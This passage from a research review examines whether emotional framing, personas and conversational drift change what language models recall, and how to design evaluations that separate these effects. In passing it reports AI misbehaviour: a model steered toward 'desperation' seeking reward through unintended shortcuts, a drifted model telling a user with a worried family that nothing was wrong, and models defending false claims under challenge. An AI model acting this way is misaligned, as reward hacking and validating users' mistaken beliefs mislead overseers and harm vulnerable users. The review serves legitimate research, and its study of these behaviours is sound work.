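where τ is the lowest projection they allow. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, capping adds three units of *v*. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This is evidence that keeping a model near the assistant end doesn't impair its recall. It doesn't show what happens to recall when a model moves away.

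Some drifted models did say alarming things. One told a user whose family was worried that the user was not losing touch with reality, but with capping it replied more carefully. This looks like an assertion effect, but it comes from a case study in which another model played the user, and the claim can't be checked against a simple answer key.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) describes an Anthropic study that identified 171 emotional states in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers amplified "desperation", the model became 14 times as likely to seek a reward through an unintended shortcut. An internal representation of emotion can therefore change what a model does. But the result is weak evidence about recall, because a model can cheat at a task without forgetting any facts.

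Glover ran his own experiment on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. He recorded the emotional part of its activations while it processed a frightening experience, then added this pattern back while the model continued a new story. Another model rated the threat in each continuation from 1 to 10. In a scene on a quiet street after dark, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.9. Both the calmer and the more threatening continuations are legitimate fiction, so the change is closer to a selection or presentation effect than to a factual error.

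In a second task, the model made good choices 52% of the time with a written reminder of past events, and 80% of the time with both the reminder and the emotional pattern. The pattern alone did not improve its choices, so the pattern seems to have affected how the model used information already in the prompt. This is a single-author study of one small model, and the intervention was stronger in the second task than in the first. Neither task tests factual recall.

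### A classifier for true and false answers

The most direct evidence on how conversations affect a model's representation of truth comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and began with yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The right answer was "yes" for half of the questions.

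They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether the answer was true. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represented a false answer even if the model would never have given that answer itself. Much like the assistant axis, the classifier finds a direction in the activations and scores each answer by its position along it.

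The first classifier failed when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a couple of examples, the classifier scored false answers as true and true answers as false. The instruction presumably hadn't changed what the model represented as true. The classifier had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true one.

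They therefore trained a new classifier on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and in both cases labelled the answers by whether they were actually true. To succeed, the classifier had to find a direction that separated true from false whether or not the model was supposed to tell the truth.

They summarise its results with a *margin score*. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer *a* to question *q*, then

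margin = Σ_q [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false ones do. Suppose a set contains two questions about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual traditions. The scores in this table are invented.

| Question | Before: true answer | Before: false answer | After: true answer | After: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
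| Can an X-ray show chakras? (No) | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? (Yes) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The margin is 3 + 2 = 5 before the conversation and −4 + 2 = −2 afterwards. Its sign has reversed, although the classifier still gets the second question right. A spiritual character would have no reason to deny where the idea came from. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the margin unchanged, which is useful because a conversation can shift all the scores in one direction.

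### Conversations that reversed the margin

Lampinen and colleagues then inserted complete conversations before the questions, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, a model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general facts.

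Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the result was similar when Lampinen and colleagues had it write its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. When Gemma's side of the conversation contained a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions about that subject hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved the margin somewhat more, but far less than the conversations had. A story's false claims belong to its fictional world, whereas in the conversations the model had apparently made the false claims itself. The comparison is imperfect because each story and conversation had its own questions, and some answers may be easier to influence than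 others.

Lampinen and colleagues also report how often Gemma's own answers were correct. Few other studies measure factual accuracy after a change of character.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

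The chakra result is too extreme to be explained by a simple loss of knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would get about half the answers right. To get every one wrong, its answers must depend on something closely correlated with the truth, such as the views of a character who is wrong about all of them. This is good evidence of an assertion effect. However, the question sets are small, with percentages consistent with 18 questions about chakras and 22 about consciousness, and some of the "true" answers about machine consciousness are disputable.

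Accuracy on general facts fell much less, by four percentage points after either conversation. That could be a small access effect, or the character could have influenced a few unrelated answers. The accuracy figures don't include a neutral conversation of similar length, so length alone might also explain the fall. The boundary of a "subject" isn't always obvious. "Are you a large language model?" was meant as a general question, but it was no longer one when the character claimed to be a god.

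### Three readings of the reversal

The conversation may have changed what the model believes. This would be the most worrying explanation, because asking for an honest answer wouldn't help. Alternatively, the model may represent what its current character holds to be true and still have the ordinary facts available for other characters. A third possibility is that in these conversations the classifier tracks something that usually accompanies truth, such as how well an answer fits the preceding text, rather than truth itself.

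Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a fundamental change of belief. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing, and a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with each turn. In a separate test, they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras. The margin moved much of the way back towards the truth but did not become clearly positive.

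These results don't rule out the third reading. The opposite-day tests had already shown that a classifier can appear highly accurate while tracking something other than truth, and training on opposite-day examples only prevents that particular mistake. After a long conversation in which the model calls itself a god, "Yes" may be the more natural continuation when a user asks whether it is divine, and the classifier could be responding to that.

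Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give further reasons for doubt. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences but systematically wrong on sentences containing "not", because it had learned something about the form of the sentence. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the classifier learned. Lampinen and colleagues checked many layers and found the reversal in every layer where the classifier worked reliably, so a poor choice of layer is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible that what the direction represents changes during a conversation.

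Sturgeon and colleagues found a different pattern in their study of historical figures. They trained a classifier on plain true and false statements, then applied it to claims that a figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the existence of an invisible ether that carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. More intensive character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false claims such as denials of historical atrocities, in a model that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad examples.

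Role prompts also left the representation of truth largely unchanged, which seems to conflict with the reversal in Gemma. The two studies used different models, and a prompt that describes Darwin may have less effect than many turns of talking as a god. The choice of which statements to score probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's side of the conversation. Running both classifiers on one model after the same conversations would narrow down the cause.

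Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to the false claims. They wrote a claim into the model's side of the conversation and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Llama 3.3 70B after training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| On in-character answers | 14% | 35% |
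| On a character, more intensively | 62% | 70% |
| To be broadly malicious | 56% | 82% |

The first model defended true claims 65% of the time, so it wasn't simply conceding whenever it was challenged. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the historical figure. This fits a model that performs a character's beliefs without relying on them. The other two models are harder to describe as only performing. Claims with higher classifier scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was weak (0.21), so the classifier seems to be only a rough indicator of which claims a model will defend.

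Training can move a model along a truth direction without its position on the assistant axis being the main cause. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI. In one set, most users wanted to help others; in another, most wanted to exploit them. A truth classifier trained on the original model with statements about cities and Spanish translations scored each copy's own version of the world as truer than the alternatives. Capping drift along the assistant axis left most of the difference in beliefs intact, as did steering with emotion-related directions. This result doesn't explain the chakra conversation, because the training taught claims about users' motives rather than overturning established facts.

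Several experiments could separate the three readings:

- **Change the speaker.** After the chakra conversation, the user could ask the model to answer as a sceptical physicist. If its belief has changed, the false answers should still score as true. If it represents each character's view, the scores should switch.
- **Ask for the truth outside the role.** The user could end the role-play and ask again, much as a prompt with today's date would test the bird-name model. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence than a correct one, since the model might not have left the role.
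- **Separate a character's views from familiar wording.** Researchers could test claims that the character would accept but that the conversation never mentioned, in dry language unlike the character's own. They could also test claims that the character would reject, in its usual mystical style. If the scores follow style instead of belief, the classifier is tracking something else.
- **Train on other role-plays.** A classifier could learn to tell true from false answers across many conversations in which characters say false things, and then face the chakra conversation for the first time. If it scores the true answers higher, the model still represents the truth somewhere. If it fails, the truth might be gone, or it might be there in a form that this classifier can't detect.

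A more causal test would change the activations and see whether the answers change. Lampinen and colleagues tried a version of this using a direction taken from just before the model answers. Without a conversation, steering along this direction made the model say "Yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say "No" more often, but the effect did not reverse after the conversation about consciousness. Researchers who want to use steering to recover a model's real answer would first have to check what the direction does in that conversation.

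## How to design an evaluation that separates the possible effects

To test whether happiness, sadness or a role changes what a language model recalls, a research team can separate the possible effects by using two kinds of question, adding enough control conditions, and giving the model a second chance to answer truthfully. An ordinary benchmark score isn't enough because it doesn't show which effect changed the answers.

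### The questions

The first set has about 2,000 questions with one short answer each, such as the chemical symbol for tungsten. These answers have no emotional tone, so a change in accuracy can't be a selection effect. The team runs a pilot and drops questions that the model never gets right, since they are of little use. The model will have answered some of the remaining questions correctly by luck, and its accuracy on those will fall in the next run even with a neutral prompt. The main experiment therefore needs a new neutral run as its baseline instead of the pilot's scores.

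The second set measures selection. It covers about 300 topics, such as statins. For each topic, the team collects ten positive and ten negative facts and verifies them against reliable sources. Raters who don't know the study's purpose decide which facts count as positive.

The positive and negative facts need to match in how often the model mentions them, as well as in number. Almost any answer about statins will mention that they help prevent heart attacks, for example, while the slight rise in blood sugar might appear in half of them. The team therefore asks about each topic 50 times with a neutral prompt, counts how often each fact appears, and pairs positive and negative facts that appear about equally often. It leaves out facts that always or never appear, because their frequency can change in only one direction.

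Some pairs will match only by luck, since the standard error of a 30% rate in 50 answers is 6.5 percentage points. The team can solve this problem by using a second batch of neutral answers as the baseline. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) shows how much luck can matter. Kaplan picked two of seven behaviours for further study because they had shifted most in a preliminary run. One had shifted by about 18 points in that run, but it shifted by 12 with newly written questions.

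### The conditions

| Condition | Example of the added text | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, run twice | None | Shows how many answers change by chance |
| Happy | "I'm in such a wonderful mood today." | Emotional framing |
| Sad | "I've been feeling miserable all day." | Emotional framing |
| Role | "Answer as a bitter former expert in this subject." | A persona with a reason to slant the facts |
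| Plain text | "I'm sitting at my desk this morning." | The same length, without emotion |
| Irrelevant persona | "Answer as someone called Martin." | A persona with no reason to slant the facts |
| Faked effect | "Answer as you would if I were miserable." | The simulator control |

The wording of the question stays the same because changing it can lower accuracy more than the emotion does. Zhao and colleagues also kept their questions unchanged, but they had no unemotional sentence for comparison. The plain-text condition provides that sentence.

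Each framing needs several wordings, perhaps ten, because a single sad sentence might happen to mention despair and prompt the model to recommend a crisis line. Some wordings should come before the question and some after it. The questions also need paraphrases, so that the results don't depend on one phrasing.

An evaluation can run the neutral condition twice, which Kaplan calls a null test. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions of two small open models. On one set of questions, two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

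The team also needs to know that its evaluation can find an effect when there is one. Kaplan created known effects by fine-tuning models on medical advice and varying how much of it was harmful. A method that needs no fine-tuning is to tell the model to favour discouraging facts in a quarter of the topics, then in half, and check that the measured bias grows. The faked-effect condition instead tests whether knowing how to respond to sad people is enough to produce the shift.

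If the model can reason before it answers, the team should test it with reasoning on and off. One of Kaplan's models was trained on data that was 75% harmful, yet it behaved almost exactly like a model trained only on correct advice when it could reason. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Kaplan measured self-interested behaviour, not recall. But reasoning can also recover facts that a model fails to produce directly, so it could hide an access effect too.

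### Checking that the framing took hold

If the sad sentences don't change recall, they may have been too weak to cause sadness. Psychologists check for this by asking people how they feel. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that measured feelings before and after inducing an emotion. In one study, 31 people thought about a sad memory while listening to slow music, and their sadness rose by 1.25 standard deviations.

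To check whether the model recognized an emotion the user expressed, evaluators can ask it how the user seems to feel. To check whether the model adopted an emotion the prompt assigned to it, they can ask it to name its own mood or have raters judge the emotion in its writing.

The last two checks can give different results. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of inducing emotions in Llama-3.1-8B. With prompts, the model named the intended emotion every time, and its open-ended writing expressed it 75 to 87% of the time. With one strong steering vector, the writing expressed the intended emotion 92% of the time, but the model named it only 34% of the time, and its fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5.

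Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded any method with an average fluency below 4, reasoning that a general breakdown isn't an effect of emotion. A factual evaluation needs the same rule, because steering that ruins a model's sentences will probably ruin its answers too.

The check should run in a separate copy of the conversation, since a question about feelings would otherwise become part of the context. The team can use it to reject weak wordings before anyone looks at the accuracy scores, but shouldn't reject individual answers for not sounding sad enough, because each condition would then have a different set of questions.

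### Asking again for the truth

After each answer, the team adds a follow-up: "Setting aside any role or mood, what is the correct answer?" It does this in every condition, because a second attempt can improve accuracy by itself. These results are invented:

| | Plain text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 70% | 62% |
| Correct after the follow-up | 73% | 72% |

The role lowered accuracy by 8 points at first but by only 1 point after the follow-up. The model could still correctly answer most of the questions that account for the initial loss, which suggests an assertion effect.

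The follow-up also ends the role, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model could retrieve the fact while in character. If the role had made some facts harder to retrieve, ending it might have made them accessible again. The team can test this in another copy of the conversation by keeping the role and asking for accuracy from the start: "Stay in character, but make sure the fact is right." If accuracy returns to about 70%, the role hadn't made the facts inaccessible. If it stays at 62%, an access effect becomes more likely, although the model may instead have given the character priority over the request. In this version, the model also has no earlier wrong answer to stay consistent with.

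### Which pattern indicates which effect

| Measurement | Access effect | Selection effect | Assertion effect | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers to single-answer questions | Accuracy changes | No change | Accuracy changes | No change |
| Same questions, framing kept, accuracy requested | The change remains | No change | The change mostly disappears | No change |
| Facts in open-ended answers | Facts that are hard to recall appear more or less often | The mix of positive and negative facts changes | False claims appear or disappear | Same facts |
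| Direct questions about facts left out | Wrong more often | Right as often as usual | Right once accuracy is requested | Nothing left out |
| Order, hedging and tone | May change | May change | May change | Changes |

"Change" means a difference from the plain-text condition or, when the prompt assigns a role, from the irrelevant persona. If the irrelevant persona lowers accuracy as much as the bitter expert does, bitterness isn't the cause.

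The team should count refusals and replies that don't address the question separately, so that they aren't mistaken for lost knowledge. A framing can also have more than one effect at once. A model playing a bitter expert might leave out the benefits of statins and exaggerate the harms in the same answer, so the team should report a separate result for each measurement instead of putting each framing in one category.

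### A congruence score

For the open-ended topics, the team asks for exactly six facts. Let *P* be the share of the listed positive facts that an answer includes and *N* the share of the listed negative facts. Then

congruence = (P − N) under happy framing − (P − N) under sad framing

This is the word-list formula from mood research, but with shares instead of counts. In this invented example, the list has ten facts of each kind, and the model gives only facts that are on it.

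| Framing | Positive facts per answer | Negative facts per answer | P | N | P − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 3.4 | 2.6 | 34% | 26% | +8 points |
| Neutral | 3.1 | 2.9 | 31% | 29% | +2 points |
| Sad | 2.9 | 3.1 | 29% | 31% | −2 points |

The congruence score is 8 − (−2) = 10 percentage points, which means that an average happy answer has only half a positive fact more than a sad one and half a negative fact fewer. Measured against the neutral row, happiness accounts for 6 of the 10 points and sadness for 4.

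Asking for a fixed number of facts prevents a change in answer length from looking like a change in bias. Suppose the model chooses how long its answers are, and its neutral answers include 60% of the positive facts and 40% of the negative ones, so *P − N* is 20 points. If its sad answers are half as long but otherwise the same, they include 30% and 20%, and *P − N* falls to 10. This would look like a shift toward negative facts, though only the length changed. Matching positive and negative facts by how often they appear also reduces this problem. But few users ask for exactly six facts, so the team should repeat the test with answers of any length and report both scores.

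When the evaluation tests a role, raters can sort the facts by how much they matter to the character. Researchers can then use the same formula to compare the relevant and irrelevant facts under two roles.

### Translating human effect sizes

Human experiments give a rough idea of how large a shift to look for, but they usually report it as *d*. If an outcome has only two possibilities, a common conversion is

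log odds ratio = d × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × d

where the odds of something with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The conversion assumes that a bell-shaped *logistic* distribution underlies the two outcomes. RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, attributes this method to Hasselblad and Hedges (1995). The standard deviation of the basic logistic distribution is π/√3, so a shift of *d* standard deviations is a shift of *d* × π/√3 in the log odds.

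The meta-analysis by Matt and colleagues gave *d* = −0.12 for people in an induced depressed mood. Ignoring the sign, this converts to a change in log odds of 0.12 × 1.81, or about 0.22, which multiplies the odds by 1.24. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 55% and one of 90% to about 92%. The gap of 0.27 between induced sadness and no induction would raise 50% to 62%. These figures are relevant only to the selection test, because they measure recall of positive and negative material, not the accuracy of answers.

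Converting a model's results into *d* is riskier. In most human studies, *d* is the effect divided by the variation between people, and repeated answers from one model contain no such variation. Suppose a happy framing adds half a positive fact to the average answer. *d* would be 0.25 if people's counts had a standard deviation of 2 facts, but 1 if one model's repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.5. At temperature 0, the answers to a repeated prompt might not vary at all, which would leave *d* undefined.

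When the same questions are asked in two conditions, the effect size used for such designs, *d_z*, depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that *d_z* divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. It equals the ordinary *d* only if the correlation is 0.5, and it is more than twice as large if the correlation is 0.9. The team can avoid this dependence by reporting the difference in percentage points or log odds.

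### How many questions

When a model answers the same questions with and without a framing, only those whose result changes carry information about which condition is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The number of questions the team needs therefore depends on *p*, the share of questions whose result changes, and on *δ*, the net change in accuracy:

n = [(1.96√p + 0.84√(p − δ²)) / δ]²

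The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level for a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of size *δ*, at 80%. The manual for the *power pairedproportions* command in Stata, a statistics program, attributes the formula to Connor (1987).

Suppose that 10% of results change and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, so 6% of questions go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right. Then

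n = [(0.620 + 0.266) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,960 questions

The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Share of results that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 155 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 625 |

The two neutral runs give a first estimate of *p*, and a small pilot with the framing gives a better one.

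If the team used different questions in each condition, it would need many more. For accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, the number in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 70% and 68%, this gives about 8,400 questions in each set, or 16,800 in total. The paired design needs fewer because a hard question is hard in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15. The reduction here is larger, a factor of 4.3, because the example assumes that a single model gives the same result in both conditions on 90% of the questions.

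Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with several common calculators, which are designed for separate samples. A user might try to adapt their output by multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. With three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala compares, this gives about half the correct number of questions (in one example, 515 instead of 1,028).

Asking each question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller differences detectable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions in which asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less because they average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation between questions.

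Zhao and colleagues removed the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Miller advises against this unless the researchers want to study the model at temperature 0. Suppose that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets every question with a chance above one half right and misses the rest, which raises its accuracy to 75%.

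For the open-ended topics, the team computes one congruence score per topic. If these scores have a standard deviation of *s*, detecting an average congruence of δ requires about (2.8 × s/δ)² topics. With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting an average congruence of 5 points requires about 283 topics, so the team plans for 300.

### Questions that aren't independent

The calculation for single-answer questions assumes that each one provides separate evidence. Six paraphrases of one question don't, any more than EMOFACT's eight emotional versions of each question did. If there are *m* paraphrases for each fact and *r* is the correlation between their changes in score, the variance of the result grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

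design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With six paraphrases per fact and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5. Asking 1,960 questions about 327 facts would give as much information as 784 independent questions, and the smallest shift the team could reliably detect would rise from 2 points to 3.2. For the same number of answers, the team would do better to use more facts and ask about each one in a single, randomly chosen phrasing.

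If the team uses several paraphrases of each question, it has to analyse them as a group, because ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more precise than it is. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. Kaplan, who used six paraphrases per question, drew whole questions at random with all their paraphrases, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much it varied.

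The wording of the framing is another source of variation. Ten sad sentences are a sample of the many ways to sound sad, and testing just one of them on 2,000 questions can't show how much the result depends on its wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that left out variation from choices such as the prompt's phrasing and the judge model were 53 to 70% too small in two applications. More data makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around an estimate that may be specific to one prompt.

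One solution is a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends mixed models as one way to separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The team could add the framing's wording as another source of variation.

### Too many comparisons

Three framings, four effects and five subject areas give 60 comparisons. Even if framing does nothing, about three of them will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The team should therefore choose a few main tests before collecting data, perhaps one for each effect.

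The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With four tests, each one needs a *p*-value below 1.25%, and the required number of questions rises from 1,960 to about 2,780. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 1.25%, the next with 1.67%, the third with 2.5% and the last with 5%, and stops at the first *p*-value that is above its threshold. If the *p*-values were 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, two effects would pass under Holm's method and only one under Bonferroni's.

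The remaining comparisons can still appear in the results, with intervals but without claims of significance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, similarly tests its hypotheses on pooled data, and its software labels any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles paired scores, groups of related questions and corrections for multiple tests.

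The team should also decide in advance which version of McNemar's test to use. In Kotawala's example, two models differed by about half a point on 10,042 questions, and one version of the test gave *p* = 0.049 while another gave *p* = 0.054. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the standard and *mid-p* versions detect real differences better than the exact conditional version.

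### When a framing seems to do nothing

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a framing has no effect, because the study may have been too small. Lakens recommends an *equivalence test*, which asks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The researchers first choose a range around zero, such as −2 to +2 percentage points. If the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it, they can reject larger effects at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% because the method tests each end of the range separately, at 5% each.)

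Suppose that 98 of 1,960 answers go from right to wrong under a sad framing and another 98 go from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy is zero, with a standard error of about √(0.10/1,960), or 0.7 points. The 90% interval is 1.645 standard errors either side of zero, or −1.2 to +1.2 points, so the team can rule out a 2-point effect. With 200 questions and the same rate of change, the interval would be −3.7 to +3.7 points, which is too wide to rule out a 2-point effect.

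The team needs about 2,140 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point effect when the true effect is zero, slightly more than it needs to detect a 2-point effect. A very large study can also find an effect that is significant but negligible. With 20,000 questions, a half-point loss would be significant and still well inside the range.

Choosing the range means judging how large an effect must be to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better after an improvement of 9 millimetres. Factual accuracy has no such standard. One extra error in 50 answers might be acceptable in a quiz but not in advice about drug doses. The team has to pick the range before seeing the results. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference and acknowledges that this wasn't fixed before the measurements.

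The average can still hide changes to individual answers, and 196 changed in this example. If about 196 also change between the two neutral runs, there is no sign that the sad framing has an effect. If only 80 do, the framing is changing answers in both directions, and the team should test whether plain text of the same length does too.

### Graders that can see the emotion

The team will probably use another language model to grade the thousands of free-text answers, and the framing can influence that grader too. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a tone bias, in which an AI judge mistakes polite or emotional wording for quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a similar bias towards positive or negative emotion in the catalogue it uses to test current judges.

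Emotional framing can change the tone of the answers, so the grader's mistakes may differ between conditions. Kaplan points out that if a judge makes the same mistakes before and after a change, they cancel out, so a biased grader does little harm in many comparisons. But mistakes that depend on tone can create a false effect. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time in both conditions, and the grader wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers in a plain tone and 7% of those in a mournful tone. If it makes no other mistakes, the measured scores are 67.2% and 65.1%. This 2.1-point difference is as large as the effect the evaluation was built to detect, and asking more questions would only make the false result look more certain.

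The team can reduce the problem by showing the grader only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, without the user's sad sentence or the name of the condition. The reply may still sound mournful, so a separate model can first reduce it to a bare claim, such as "muscle symptoms: 1% in the first year". That model might also misread emotional replies, so the team needs to test this step. It can take a few hundred answers that it knows to be right or wrong, rewrite each one in a happy, sad and plain tone without changing the facts, and check that the grades stay the same.

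People should also grade a sample of replies from every condition without knowing which condition each reply came from. For Kaplan's study, the author and an AI assistant labelled 60 replies without seeing the classifier's labels, and the classifier agreed with them 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position. When the classifier scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but it could still be making the same mistake about sad answers each time.

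A more capable grader helps somewhat. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found bias in every judge model it tested, though less in the more capable ones. Adding more graders helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges are about as useful as two independent ones.

Exact matching against an answer key avoids tone bias but can penalise reworded answers, as with TriviaQA. For presentation effects, the grader has to see the tone, since tone is part of what the team is measuring. A separate grader should score order, hedging and emphasis so that judgements of presentation can't affect the factual score.
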